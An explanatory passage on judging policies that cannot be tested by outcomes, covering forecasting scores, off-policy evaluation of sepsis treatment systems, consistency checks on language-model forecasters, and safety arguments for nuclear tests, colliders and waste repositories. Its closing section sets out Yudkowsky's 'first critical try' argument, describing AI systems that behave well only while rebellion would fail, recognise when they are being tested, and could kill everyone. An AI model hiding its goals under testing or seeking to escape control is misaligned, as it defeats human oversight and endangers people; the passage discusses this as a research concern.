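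Suppose two panels estimate how much the new curriculum will raise yearly earnings at age 35. The panels don't communicate, and each member is scored on how close their estimate is to the other panel's median. Ana, on the first panel, thinks the effect is £800. She expects the others to have the same evidence and to take the question seriously, so £800 is also her best guess at their median. If that median turns out to be £700, she is off by £100, while a colleague who wrote £2,000 without thinking is off by £1,300. When Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers became known, the forecasts were about as accurate as those produced under ordinary scoring.

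But suppose both panels have read a study that puts the effect at £2,000, and only Ana notices an arithmetic mistake in it. The correct figure is £200. If she reports that, she will be about £1,800 away from the other panel's estimate, so she will score best by repeating the mistake. She can report the correct figure without lowering her score only if she can show the other panel what she found.

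A self-resolving prediction market gives later forecasters a chance to correct earlier ones. In the design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen (2023), people make forecasts one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has some chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the true answer, and most of the other forecasters earn more if they moved the market further towards it.

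The original design uses a logarithmic score, but squared distances illustrate the idea. Suppose the question is whether the curriculum will raise earnings at all, and the market opens at 50%. Ben moves it to 60%, Carla to 75%, and Dev to 65%, which is the closing forecast. Ben moved the market from 15 points away from that forecast to 5 points away, so he earns 15² − 5², or 200. Carla moved it from 5 points away to 10, so she loses 75. Dev, as the last forecaster, gets a fixed fee.

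Under the designers' assumptions, honesty is everyone's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. Other outcomes are also possible. If everyone expects the others to leave the market at 50%, anyone who moves it will lose.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the forecasters are AI systems. Two panels of copies of one model would reach nearly the same median whether or not that median was right. A city that uses reciprocal scoring should therefore draw its panels from different models and from people. It should also include questions that resolve within a year or two, since poor answers to those would be a reason to doubt a panel's answers about 2055.

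### Whether distant effects leave us clueless

Some philosophers think the problem is much more fundamental than poor forecasts. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and our own acts may have equally remote effects.

Small acts can have large effects far in the future by changing who is born. A repair crew that delays traffic for five minutes may change when a couple gets home, and so which child they conceive. That child's acts change other lives, and the effects continue for as long as there are people. The unforeseeable effects of almost any act are therefore likely to be far larger than the foreseeable ones. Lenman concludes that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences,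 can't tell us what to do.

The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, because the delay is as likely to prevent the birth of a tyrant as to cause it. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the two possibilities as equally likely. He adds that even if it does, the foreseeable effects are a very small consideration compared with everything at stake.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts the reply for cases like that of the repair crew. For every story in which the delay does harm, there is an equally plausible one in which punctuality does. If the visit saves £300 on average and the rest cancels, its expected value is still £300. Although the unknown effects are much larger than £300, they give no reason to prefer either choice.

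Greaves is more worried about cases in which we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that prevents malaria deaths. Saving children also affects the size of the future population, which could be good or bad for many reasons, and those effects won't necessarily balance.

A flood barrier raises the same difficulty. Suppose it would prevent £400 million of damage by 2100, but would also encourage people to build behind it. If it failed in the following century, the extra buildings would add £10 billion to the losses. With a 1% chance of failure, the barrier is worth £300 million overall, but with a 10% chance, it does £600 million more harm than good. The barrier is worthwhile only if the chance is below 4%, and experts may have no good grounds for saying whether it is.

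One response is to settle on a best guess, since the city has to do something, but the answer may then depend on an arbitrary choice between 3% and 5%. Another is to use the whole range and accept that neither option is better. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that on this approach we may not even be able to say that a highly effective charity does more good than an ordinary one. A third response, closer to Lenman's own, is to act on other moral reasons, such as a duty to the people who live by the river now.

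More practically, the city can also change the option by limiting building behind the barrier. If a failure would then add £2 billion to the losses instead of £10 billion, the barrier is worth between £200 million and £380 million across the whole range of expert estimates of the chance of failure, so the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. For the rest, the city has to rely on the argument that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, which is more convincing for a five-minute delay than for a structure that will determine where people live for generations.

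## Testing a policy before it runs

A policy is a rule, so people can examine it before it decides anything, even if it relies on forecasts about 2055 that nobody can score for decades. They can compare it with old records, run it in a simulator, prove that it has certain properties, or check the forecasts behind it for contradictions. The tests that need the most data on past outcomes are the hardest to apply to a choice nobody has made before.

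### Borrowing an old policy's results

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. Hospitals are an obvious place to use it, because trying out a bad treatment policy could kill people. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Rₙ.

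N is the number of records, Rₙ is the result in record n, and wₙ is that record's weight. Each step in the record has a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The weight is the product of these ratios.

Suppose a city's dispatchers toss a coin for each damp patch to decide whether to send a crew now or in a week, and the city wants to know what would happen if crews always went immediately. Each record of an immediate visit gets a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, and each record of a delayed visit gets 0. Out of 1,000 records, about 500 count, each twice, which is plenty for a good estimate.

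Over several steps, the weights multiply. If each record contains twenty random choices between two actions, on average only one record in 1,048,576 matches a fixed new policy at every step, and that record gets a weight of 1,048,576. With a million records, there is a 39% chance that none match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the policy is. If one matches, the estimate depends entirely on that record. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which prevents absurdly large estimates but introduces a bias. It still needs matching records to produce an estimate.

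Qiu and colleagues point out that the variance of such estimates generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their delivery system avoids this problem by evaluating only small changes to current practice. If the city's new policy sent a crew immediately 55% of the time instead of 50%, the average squared weight would be 1.01 per step, or 1.22 over twenty steps. A million records would then be about as informative as 820,000 made under the new policy. But the method works only near current practice, so it can't evaluate a new flood barrier.

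The formula also assumes that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take, and that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Coin-tossing dispatchers satisfy the second condition, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. They give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, and a doctor may notice signs of danger without recording them.

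### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is the main cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned a policy from intensive-care records. The system sorted patients into 750 states and recommended doses every four hours, aiming to keep patients alive for 90 days. The researchers reported that its choices had, on average, a reliably higher value than doctors' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

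Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had already found serious problems with both kinds of evidence. They trained their own sepsis policy and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had been treated as the policy recommended throughout, and they stayed an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients generally. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

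One of the standard estimators gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had given them neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the learned policy's, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern for the policy of never treating and for one that chose doses at random.

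After the AI Clinician appeared, another group of critics, Jeter and colleagues, reported a similarly high score for giving no drugs. The system's creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the comparison was unfair because the weighting discards every patient who received a drug. They argued that a bias towards untreated patients could not explain their own system's score, since it tended to recommend more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that in more than two-thirds of the 750 states, over 5% of doctors had made the choice it recommended.

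That is somewhat reassuring about a single dose, but much less so about a whole course of treatment. If exactly 5% of patients matched at each step, and the steps were independent, only one patient in 3.2 million would match for five steps. The creators stressed that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready to treat patients.

Later work has confirmed that the records are a large part of the problem. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that when researchers tried the AI Clinician on emergency-department data, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still recommends treating the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses for doctors to test.

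More records don't necessarily help. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance weighting left an effective sample of only about 94, so Rhee instead fitted a model of the long-run results of each choice. One version showed a learned policy outperforming doctors (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for hidden causes.

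But the policy's score depended on patients' disability three months later, which largely reflected how ill they had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome predicted by patients' initial condition, the gain shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may remove up to about 27% of a real effect, which is far too little to explain the drop.

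Old records also can't show how people will respond to a new system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended the best programme for each jobseeker. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Yunfan Zhao (2026) recommends moving from old records to stress tests, then to a silent trial, in which the system's recommendations don't affect care, and only then to controlled use with patients. A hospital can run all these stages because new patients keep arriving.

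### A test that can refuse

An estimate from old records always gives a number, even when the data are too thin to support one. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a safer arrangement in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines what counts as unacceptable behaviour and chooses δ, the highest tolerable chance of getting an unacceptable policy. The algorithm then works in three steps:

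1. It divides the data into two parts and uses the first to find a promising policy.
2. It uses the second part, which played no role in that search, to calculate a cautious upper limit on how badly the policy might behave.
3. If the limit is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a city will accept a repair policy only if it leads to avoidable water damage in at most 5% of cases, and sets δ at 5%. For n independent cases, a simple upper limit on the true damage rate is the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If the observed rate is 3% in 1,000 held-out cases, the limit is 6.9% and the algorithm returns no policy. With the same rate in 10,000 cases, the limit is 4.2% and the algorithm returns the policy.

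Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on predictions of students' grades, where the unacceptable behaviour was gender bias, and on insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. For a sequence of decisions, the held-out records usually come from an old policy, so the algorithm has to weight them, which causes the same difficulty over long horizons. With twenty random choices between two actions, a weight can be as high as 1,048,576, and the simple limit would need about 16 million billion records to come within one percentage point of the estimate. The algorithm would almost certainly return no policy, which is less misleading than a high score based on one patient.

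The guarantee can fail without warning if the future differs from the records, or if the user's definition leaves out something important. Developers can also undermine it by testing policies until one passes. If they test twenty unacceptable policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A 5% chance of error may be tolerable for repairs, where complaints would reveal the mistake within weeks, but it is much harder to accept when nobody can reverse the policy.

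### Simulating the future and replaying the past

A simulator can produce results that no record contains. The builder models how the world responds to each action, adjusts the model until it reproduces known events, and then runs the new policy in it thousands of times. Replay is simpler because the builder runs the policy on past events as they happened. This works well for tides, which would have been the same whatever orders an emergency system gave, but less well for people. If a system orders three needless evacuations, fewer residents may leave the fourth time, but a replay would show them leaving as before.

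The AI Clinician study tested its model of patients by simulating 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the real figure was 22.5%. This close match shows only that the model can reproduce what happened when doctors made the decisions. A new policy leads to combinations of illness and treatment that are rare in the records, so the model has little data for predicting their outcomes.

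An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues shows how wrong such guesses can be. Using a model built from the same hospital database, they estimated the value of their learned policy at about 70. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 unless patients also left intensive care much sooner. The error was visible because 70 was hardly believable, but an estimate of 40 would have been just as unfounded and would have looked like a plausible improvement over the doctors' policy.

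Suppose every storm surge on record at a city's sea wall was below two metres, and two models both reproduce the damage exactly. In one, damage rises smoothly with the height of the water, and a three-metre surge costs £90 million. In the other, the wall collapses at 2.5 metres, and the same surge costs £2 billion. The records can't help the city choose between the models, because both fit them exactly, but an engineer who understands the wall's foundations might be able to.

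A new policy may also change the relationships in the model. The economist Robert Lucas argued in a 1976 critique of economic forecasting that people adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so patterns from one policy may disappear under another. A model fitted to fifty years of building along an unprotected river is little help in predicting how many people will build there once a barrier makes it seem safe.

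Sometimes a test misleads because its scoring rule is flawed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes a cancer simulation in which a learned policy of alternating treatment and breaks kept the disease from progressing for an average of 50 months, compared with 30 months for an existing rule for taking breaks and 16 for continuous treatment. But if the disease counts as progressing only when the tumour grows during treatment, growth during breaks is ignored. Withholding treatment whenever the rules allow then gives 53.8 months, the same as the policy learned under that definition.

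Builders can catch some of these faults by hiding the most recent years from the model and checking how well it predicts them, or by running several models that fit the past equally well and checking whether their predictions differ. Testing a few obviously bad policies also helps. If a policy of never treating anyone scores well in a simulator or on old records, the test can't be trusted to rank the serious candidates.

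### What a proof covers

A formal proof can show that a system always has some property, without any outcome data. It starts from an exact description of the system and proceeds by steps that a computer can check. Ordinary testing can't show this even for small programs. A program that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

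Proofs about software can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, and nobody has to trust their reasoning because a separate program checks every step.

People still have to read carefully what the theorem states. Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That covers an enormous number of cases, but not longer inputs, and a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer. The proof also assumes that the chip running the program behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that machine, and the failure will show up only when the program is in use.

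Software suits formal proof because engineers design chips and programming languages to follow written rules. Nobody designed London that way, so it is harder to prove that a new barrier will leave the city better off in fifty years. A mathematician could prove that no water will enter the city if the sea rises by less than a certain amount, the walls hold and the gates close on every warning, but nearly all the uncertainty is about whether those conditions will be met. To prove the broader claim, someone would also have to state exactly how Londoners will live, build and vote until 2076, and what "better off" means.

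A proof can still help with the parts of a policy that run on a computer. A developer might prove, for an AI agent that may prepare payments but never send them, that no sequence of the agent's commands can release money without a person's approval. The result would hold even in situations nobody had foreseen, as long as the agent could act only through the software the proof covers. It would not show that the person read the payment before approving it.

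### Looking for contradictions

Testers can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other even without outcomes or an agreed model of the world. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed doing this for AI systems whose answers people can't judge directly. The tester writes questions whose correct answers must be related, asks the system each one separately, and looks for answers that break the relationship.

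*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. At least one figure must be too high. A system that bet on these forecasts would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for an equivalent ticket on the Republicans. Whoever sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

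Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 contradicted itself badly on 11% of question pairs that asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not, and on 59% of harder questions about conditional probabilities. Those results are old, but the researchers also tested a chess engine that was already far better than any human. In rare cases, its estimate of a player's chances changed drastically when the researchers rotated the board in a way that made no difference to the game. So a system can be superhuman on average and still make errors that a beginner can spot.

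Contradictions would be more useful if they also helped identify inaccurate forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested this by running ten consistency checks on models from 2024, using questions whose answers were already available. They measured inaccuracy by the Brier score and inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

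| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
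| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well, but part of the link arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even the models' error rates on a university-level knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting errors. The combined checks had only slightly higher correlations when inconsistency was measured the first way, but a second measure gave 0.85 and 0.66.

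Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts improved on that check but didn't reliably improve on others or become more accurate.

Newer models largely pass the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used a harder test, in which models had to infer a hidden cause from a set of records. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rapid ice melt, and says a barrier has a 30% chance of failing with rapid melt and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of failure must then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. If the forecaster gives 18% when asked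 directly for the overall chance, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

On questions with this structure, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. The differences were much larger for several other models. Within each of the seven models, answers that contradicted each other more also tended to have larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is more useful than a comparison between models, because it can help a user decide which of one model's answers to doubt. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

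Consistency and accuracy can also improve together. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reconcile forecasts on related questions by reading the reasoning behind them. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the model couldn't see the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another method removed all the contradictions but made the Brier score 4% worse. All these questions resolved within months, so nobody knows whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds for forecasts over decades. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will extend the evidence to about four years.

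A consistent forecaster can still be completely wrong. One adviser might give a large rise in sea level a 10% chance, and another might give it 90%. If each adviser's probabilities for a rise and no rise add up to 100%, and each calculates the chance of flooding correctly from them, both will pass every consistency check. A contradiction is a good reason to distrust an adviser, but when two consistent advisers disagree this much, the city has to examine their reasons.

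## Relying on an argument when no test is possible

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, the physicists of the Manhattan Project had to decide whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could rely only on a calculation, because they had no earlier records and a trial would have run the risk they were worried about.

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough, each reaction might heat the surrounding air until the fire spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took his worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe did the calculations and found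 such a fire extremely unlikely.

### Whether the air would burn

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first bombs had exploded. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy, because the fire could spread only if the heating was faster. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent.

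Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Wherever the physicists were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the bomb look more dangerous. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because too much energy would leak out of a smaller one. On the physicists' figures, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The physicists also warned that the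 argument was complicated and its experimental basis poor, and wanted more work on it.

Exaggerating the dangers protects a calculation against wrong numbers. If nitrogen reacts half as readily as the physicists assumed, the safety margin is twice as wide. But exaggerating the dangers does not protect against something they left out. They looked for omissions and considered, for instance, the hydrogen in steam that an explosion over the sea would throw up, but they could check only the reactions they thought of.

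### Castle Bravo

An omission of this kind caused an error in another Los Alamos calculation. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute much to the explosion, but the lithium-7 also broke up and released a great deal of extra energy.

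The designers had predicted about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that this miscalculation happened in a hard science, in an experiment that everyone knew to be dangerous.

Someone who read the two calculations beforehand would have had trouble telling which one was wrong. But they had different margins for error. A mistake as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the atmospheric calculation's margin of 1.6, though the bombs of 1945 would still have been far too small to heat enough air.

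### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that is the chance if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A, and write ¬A for the case in which the argument is flawed. The overall chance is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall chance is

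0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated risk. If the disaster did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

The table keeps the same two figures for the flaw and changes the stated risk.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
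| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

The possibility that an argument is flawed hardly matters for ordinary risks. A city that puts the chance of a burst pipe at 10% can ignore that possibility. But when the stated risk is already well below one in a million, lowering it further barely changes the overall risk. Reducing the overall risk significantly then requires reducing either the chance of a flaw or the danger if the argument is flawed.

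According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no physicist had published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, but one had given a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With the numbers above, that estimate is no more useful than an estimate of zero. An AI system that reports a risk of one in a billion should therefore also report how sure it is of the argument behind that figure.

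Uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate that is already almost zero can fall only slightly.

### How collider reviews added arguments

Some people feared that high-energy collisions in particle accelerators might produce something that could destroy the Earth. One candidate was a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Another was a small black hole.

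The usual reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Moon and other bodies, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce, and the Moon has survived. In 1999, physicists used this argument to estimate that the risk from strangelets at a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, was below two in a billion per year of operation.

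Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The safety argument did have a flaw, though not in the arithmetic. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because all observers would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

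For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) answered the fear of black holes with three arguments, each of which takes over if the one before it fails:

1. Several different theories imply that a black hole this small would evaporate at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made black holes like that too, and the Earth would have stopped them, with no visible harm.
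3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that they share a mistake, the chance that all three fail is just over 0.1%, about a thousand times higher. The third argument is valuable mainly because it relies on evidence from old stars, while the first relies on theories of how black holes evaporate. A second copy of the same AI model would add much less, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

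Ord and colleagues admired the LHC review but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the review had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and the LHC began colliding particles in 2009 without one.

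### How often arguments fail

The formula needs the chance that an argument is flawed, and nobody can look that up. Ord and colleagues collected several rates that might serve as a guide:

| Kind of work | How often it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that a journal retracts | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
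| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use | About 88% |

These figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the answer depends on which kind of work a safety argument most resembles. They also measure different things. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, and few such errors would overturn a conclusion. Retraction counts leave out serious errors that no one has noticed.

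It helps to ask whether an argument could fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations, a distinction Ord and colleagues draw. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of the time did not include heat from radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Independent recalculation is a good way to find mistakes like NASA's, but it would have been little help to Kelvin.

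A more direct method is to check how accurate the same experts' arguments were on questions that have been answered. Bomb designers, for example, predicted the yield of every test. Five weeks after Castle Bravo, another bomb in the same series produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield, so an outsider had reason to think the designers' predictions could be far too high as well as too low.

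Such a record can show a high failure rate but can hardly establish a very low one. To be 95% confident that fewer than one argument in 1,000 is flawed, one would have to check about 3,000 independent arguments and find them all sound. Nobody has 3,000 comparable safety arguments whose outcomes are known. The figure of one in 1,000 is therefore a judgment, and the danger if the argument fails is even harder to estimate.

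This is a real weakness, but ignoring the possibility of a flaw means giving it a probability of zero, which is certainly wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, similarly argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever rough probability estimates experts can give.

Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the formula would rule out every action, since no argument can prove that even dropping a pencil is perfectly safe. They reply that the unknown dangers of dropping it and of not dropping it cancel out, like the unknown effects of a repair crew's five-minute delay. They then apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the stated risk of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that the true risk is one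 in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million.

### Safety cases for nuclear waste

The experts assessing a collider had to predict the effects of a machine that physicists would switch on within months. Nuclear waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so whoever builds an underground repository has to argue that it will stay safe for longer than recorded history. Regulators ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the repository will keep the waste away from people.

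Finland's repository, Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres down in ancient bedrock on the country's west coast. Its builder, Posiva, plans to seal spent nuclear fuel in iron and copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and fill in the tunnels. The safety case describes these barriers and a set of scenarios. In the expected one, the canisters stay intact. In others, a canister leaves the factory with a hole in it, or an ice sheet covers the site and changes the groundwater. For each scenario, Posiva uses computer models to estimate how much radioactive material would reach the surface, and when.

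For the first several thousand years, Finnish rules limit the yearly radiation dose for the most exposed people to 0.1 millisieverts, a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources. After that, the rules instead limit how fast radioactive substances may escape, because no one can say who will live there or what they will eat. Posiva also uses evidence from outside the models, such as natural copper that has survived in rock for millions of years.

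In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify numerical models of rock and groundwater. A mathematician can verify a proof because it is a closed system, with everything relevant written down, but rock and groundwater are open systems. Scientists measure them at a limited number of boreholes and guess what lies between, and later events may add something the model lacks. Even if a model's output matches the measurements, two of its errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model may match just as well. They concluded that agreement with observations can support a model to some degree but cannot show that it is true.

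A safety case still has value despite this, because the decision-maker needs only enough confidence to prefer burying the waste to leaving it in pools and warehouses on the surface, which is also risky. But a precise estimate of the radiation dose in the year 8000 therefore deserves less trust than the reasons for thinking that several barriers would all have to fail before radiation reached people.

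Those barriers work like the collider arguments, and have the same weakness if one cause can make more than one of them fail. Water from a melting ice sheet, for example, might wash away clay and then reach the copper. The copper was disputed in Sweden, which plans to use the same design. Some researchers reported that copper corrodes in water even without oxygen, and in 2018 a court advised the government not to approve the repository until the developer had dealt with the remaining doubts about the canisters. The government approved it in 2022.

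The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed 650 metres under the New Mexico desert, holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme. Its safety case has to cover 10,000 years. In February 2014, fifteen years after the site opened, a drum burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter instead of the usual mineral kind, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. Some radioactive material reached the surface, about twenty workers received small doses, and the site took no more waste for nearly three years.

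The argument about the salt concerns the period after the site is sealed, so the accident did not refute it. But the argument relies on the assumption that the drums contain what their labels say. That assumption was wrong, and geologists had no particular reason to examine it. The mistake came to light only because the repository was still open and people were working in it.

Posiva applied for a licence to operate Onkalo in December 2021 and began a full rehearsal, without spent fuel, in August 2024. It expects to spend about a century filling the tunnels before closing them. During that time people will be able to find mistakes in the canisters and the packing, but they will not be able to see how the site behaves under an ice sheet.

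### Whether alignment must succeed on the first critical try

The main argument in AI about a choice that nobody can test concerns systems much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". A try is critical if the system is so powerful that wrong goals could lead it to kill everyone, leaving no one to try again.

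Many earlier tries would not be critical, but Yudkowsky thinks success in those is poor evidence that the critical one will succeed. A weak system may behave well only because rebellion would fail. A stronger one has options the weak one lacked, and may be able to tell when people are testing it. The developers' method has to keep working through that change on the first try. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't reach the probe once it is in space, and they have lost many probes to faults that the tests missed.

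Yudkowsky and Soares also co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, they and their colleagues say they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

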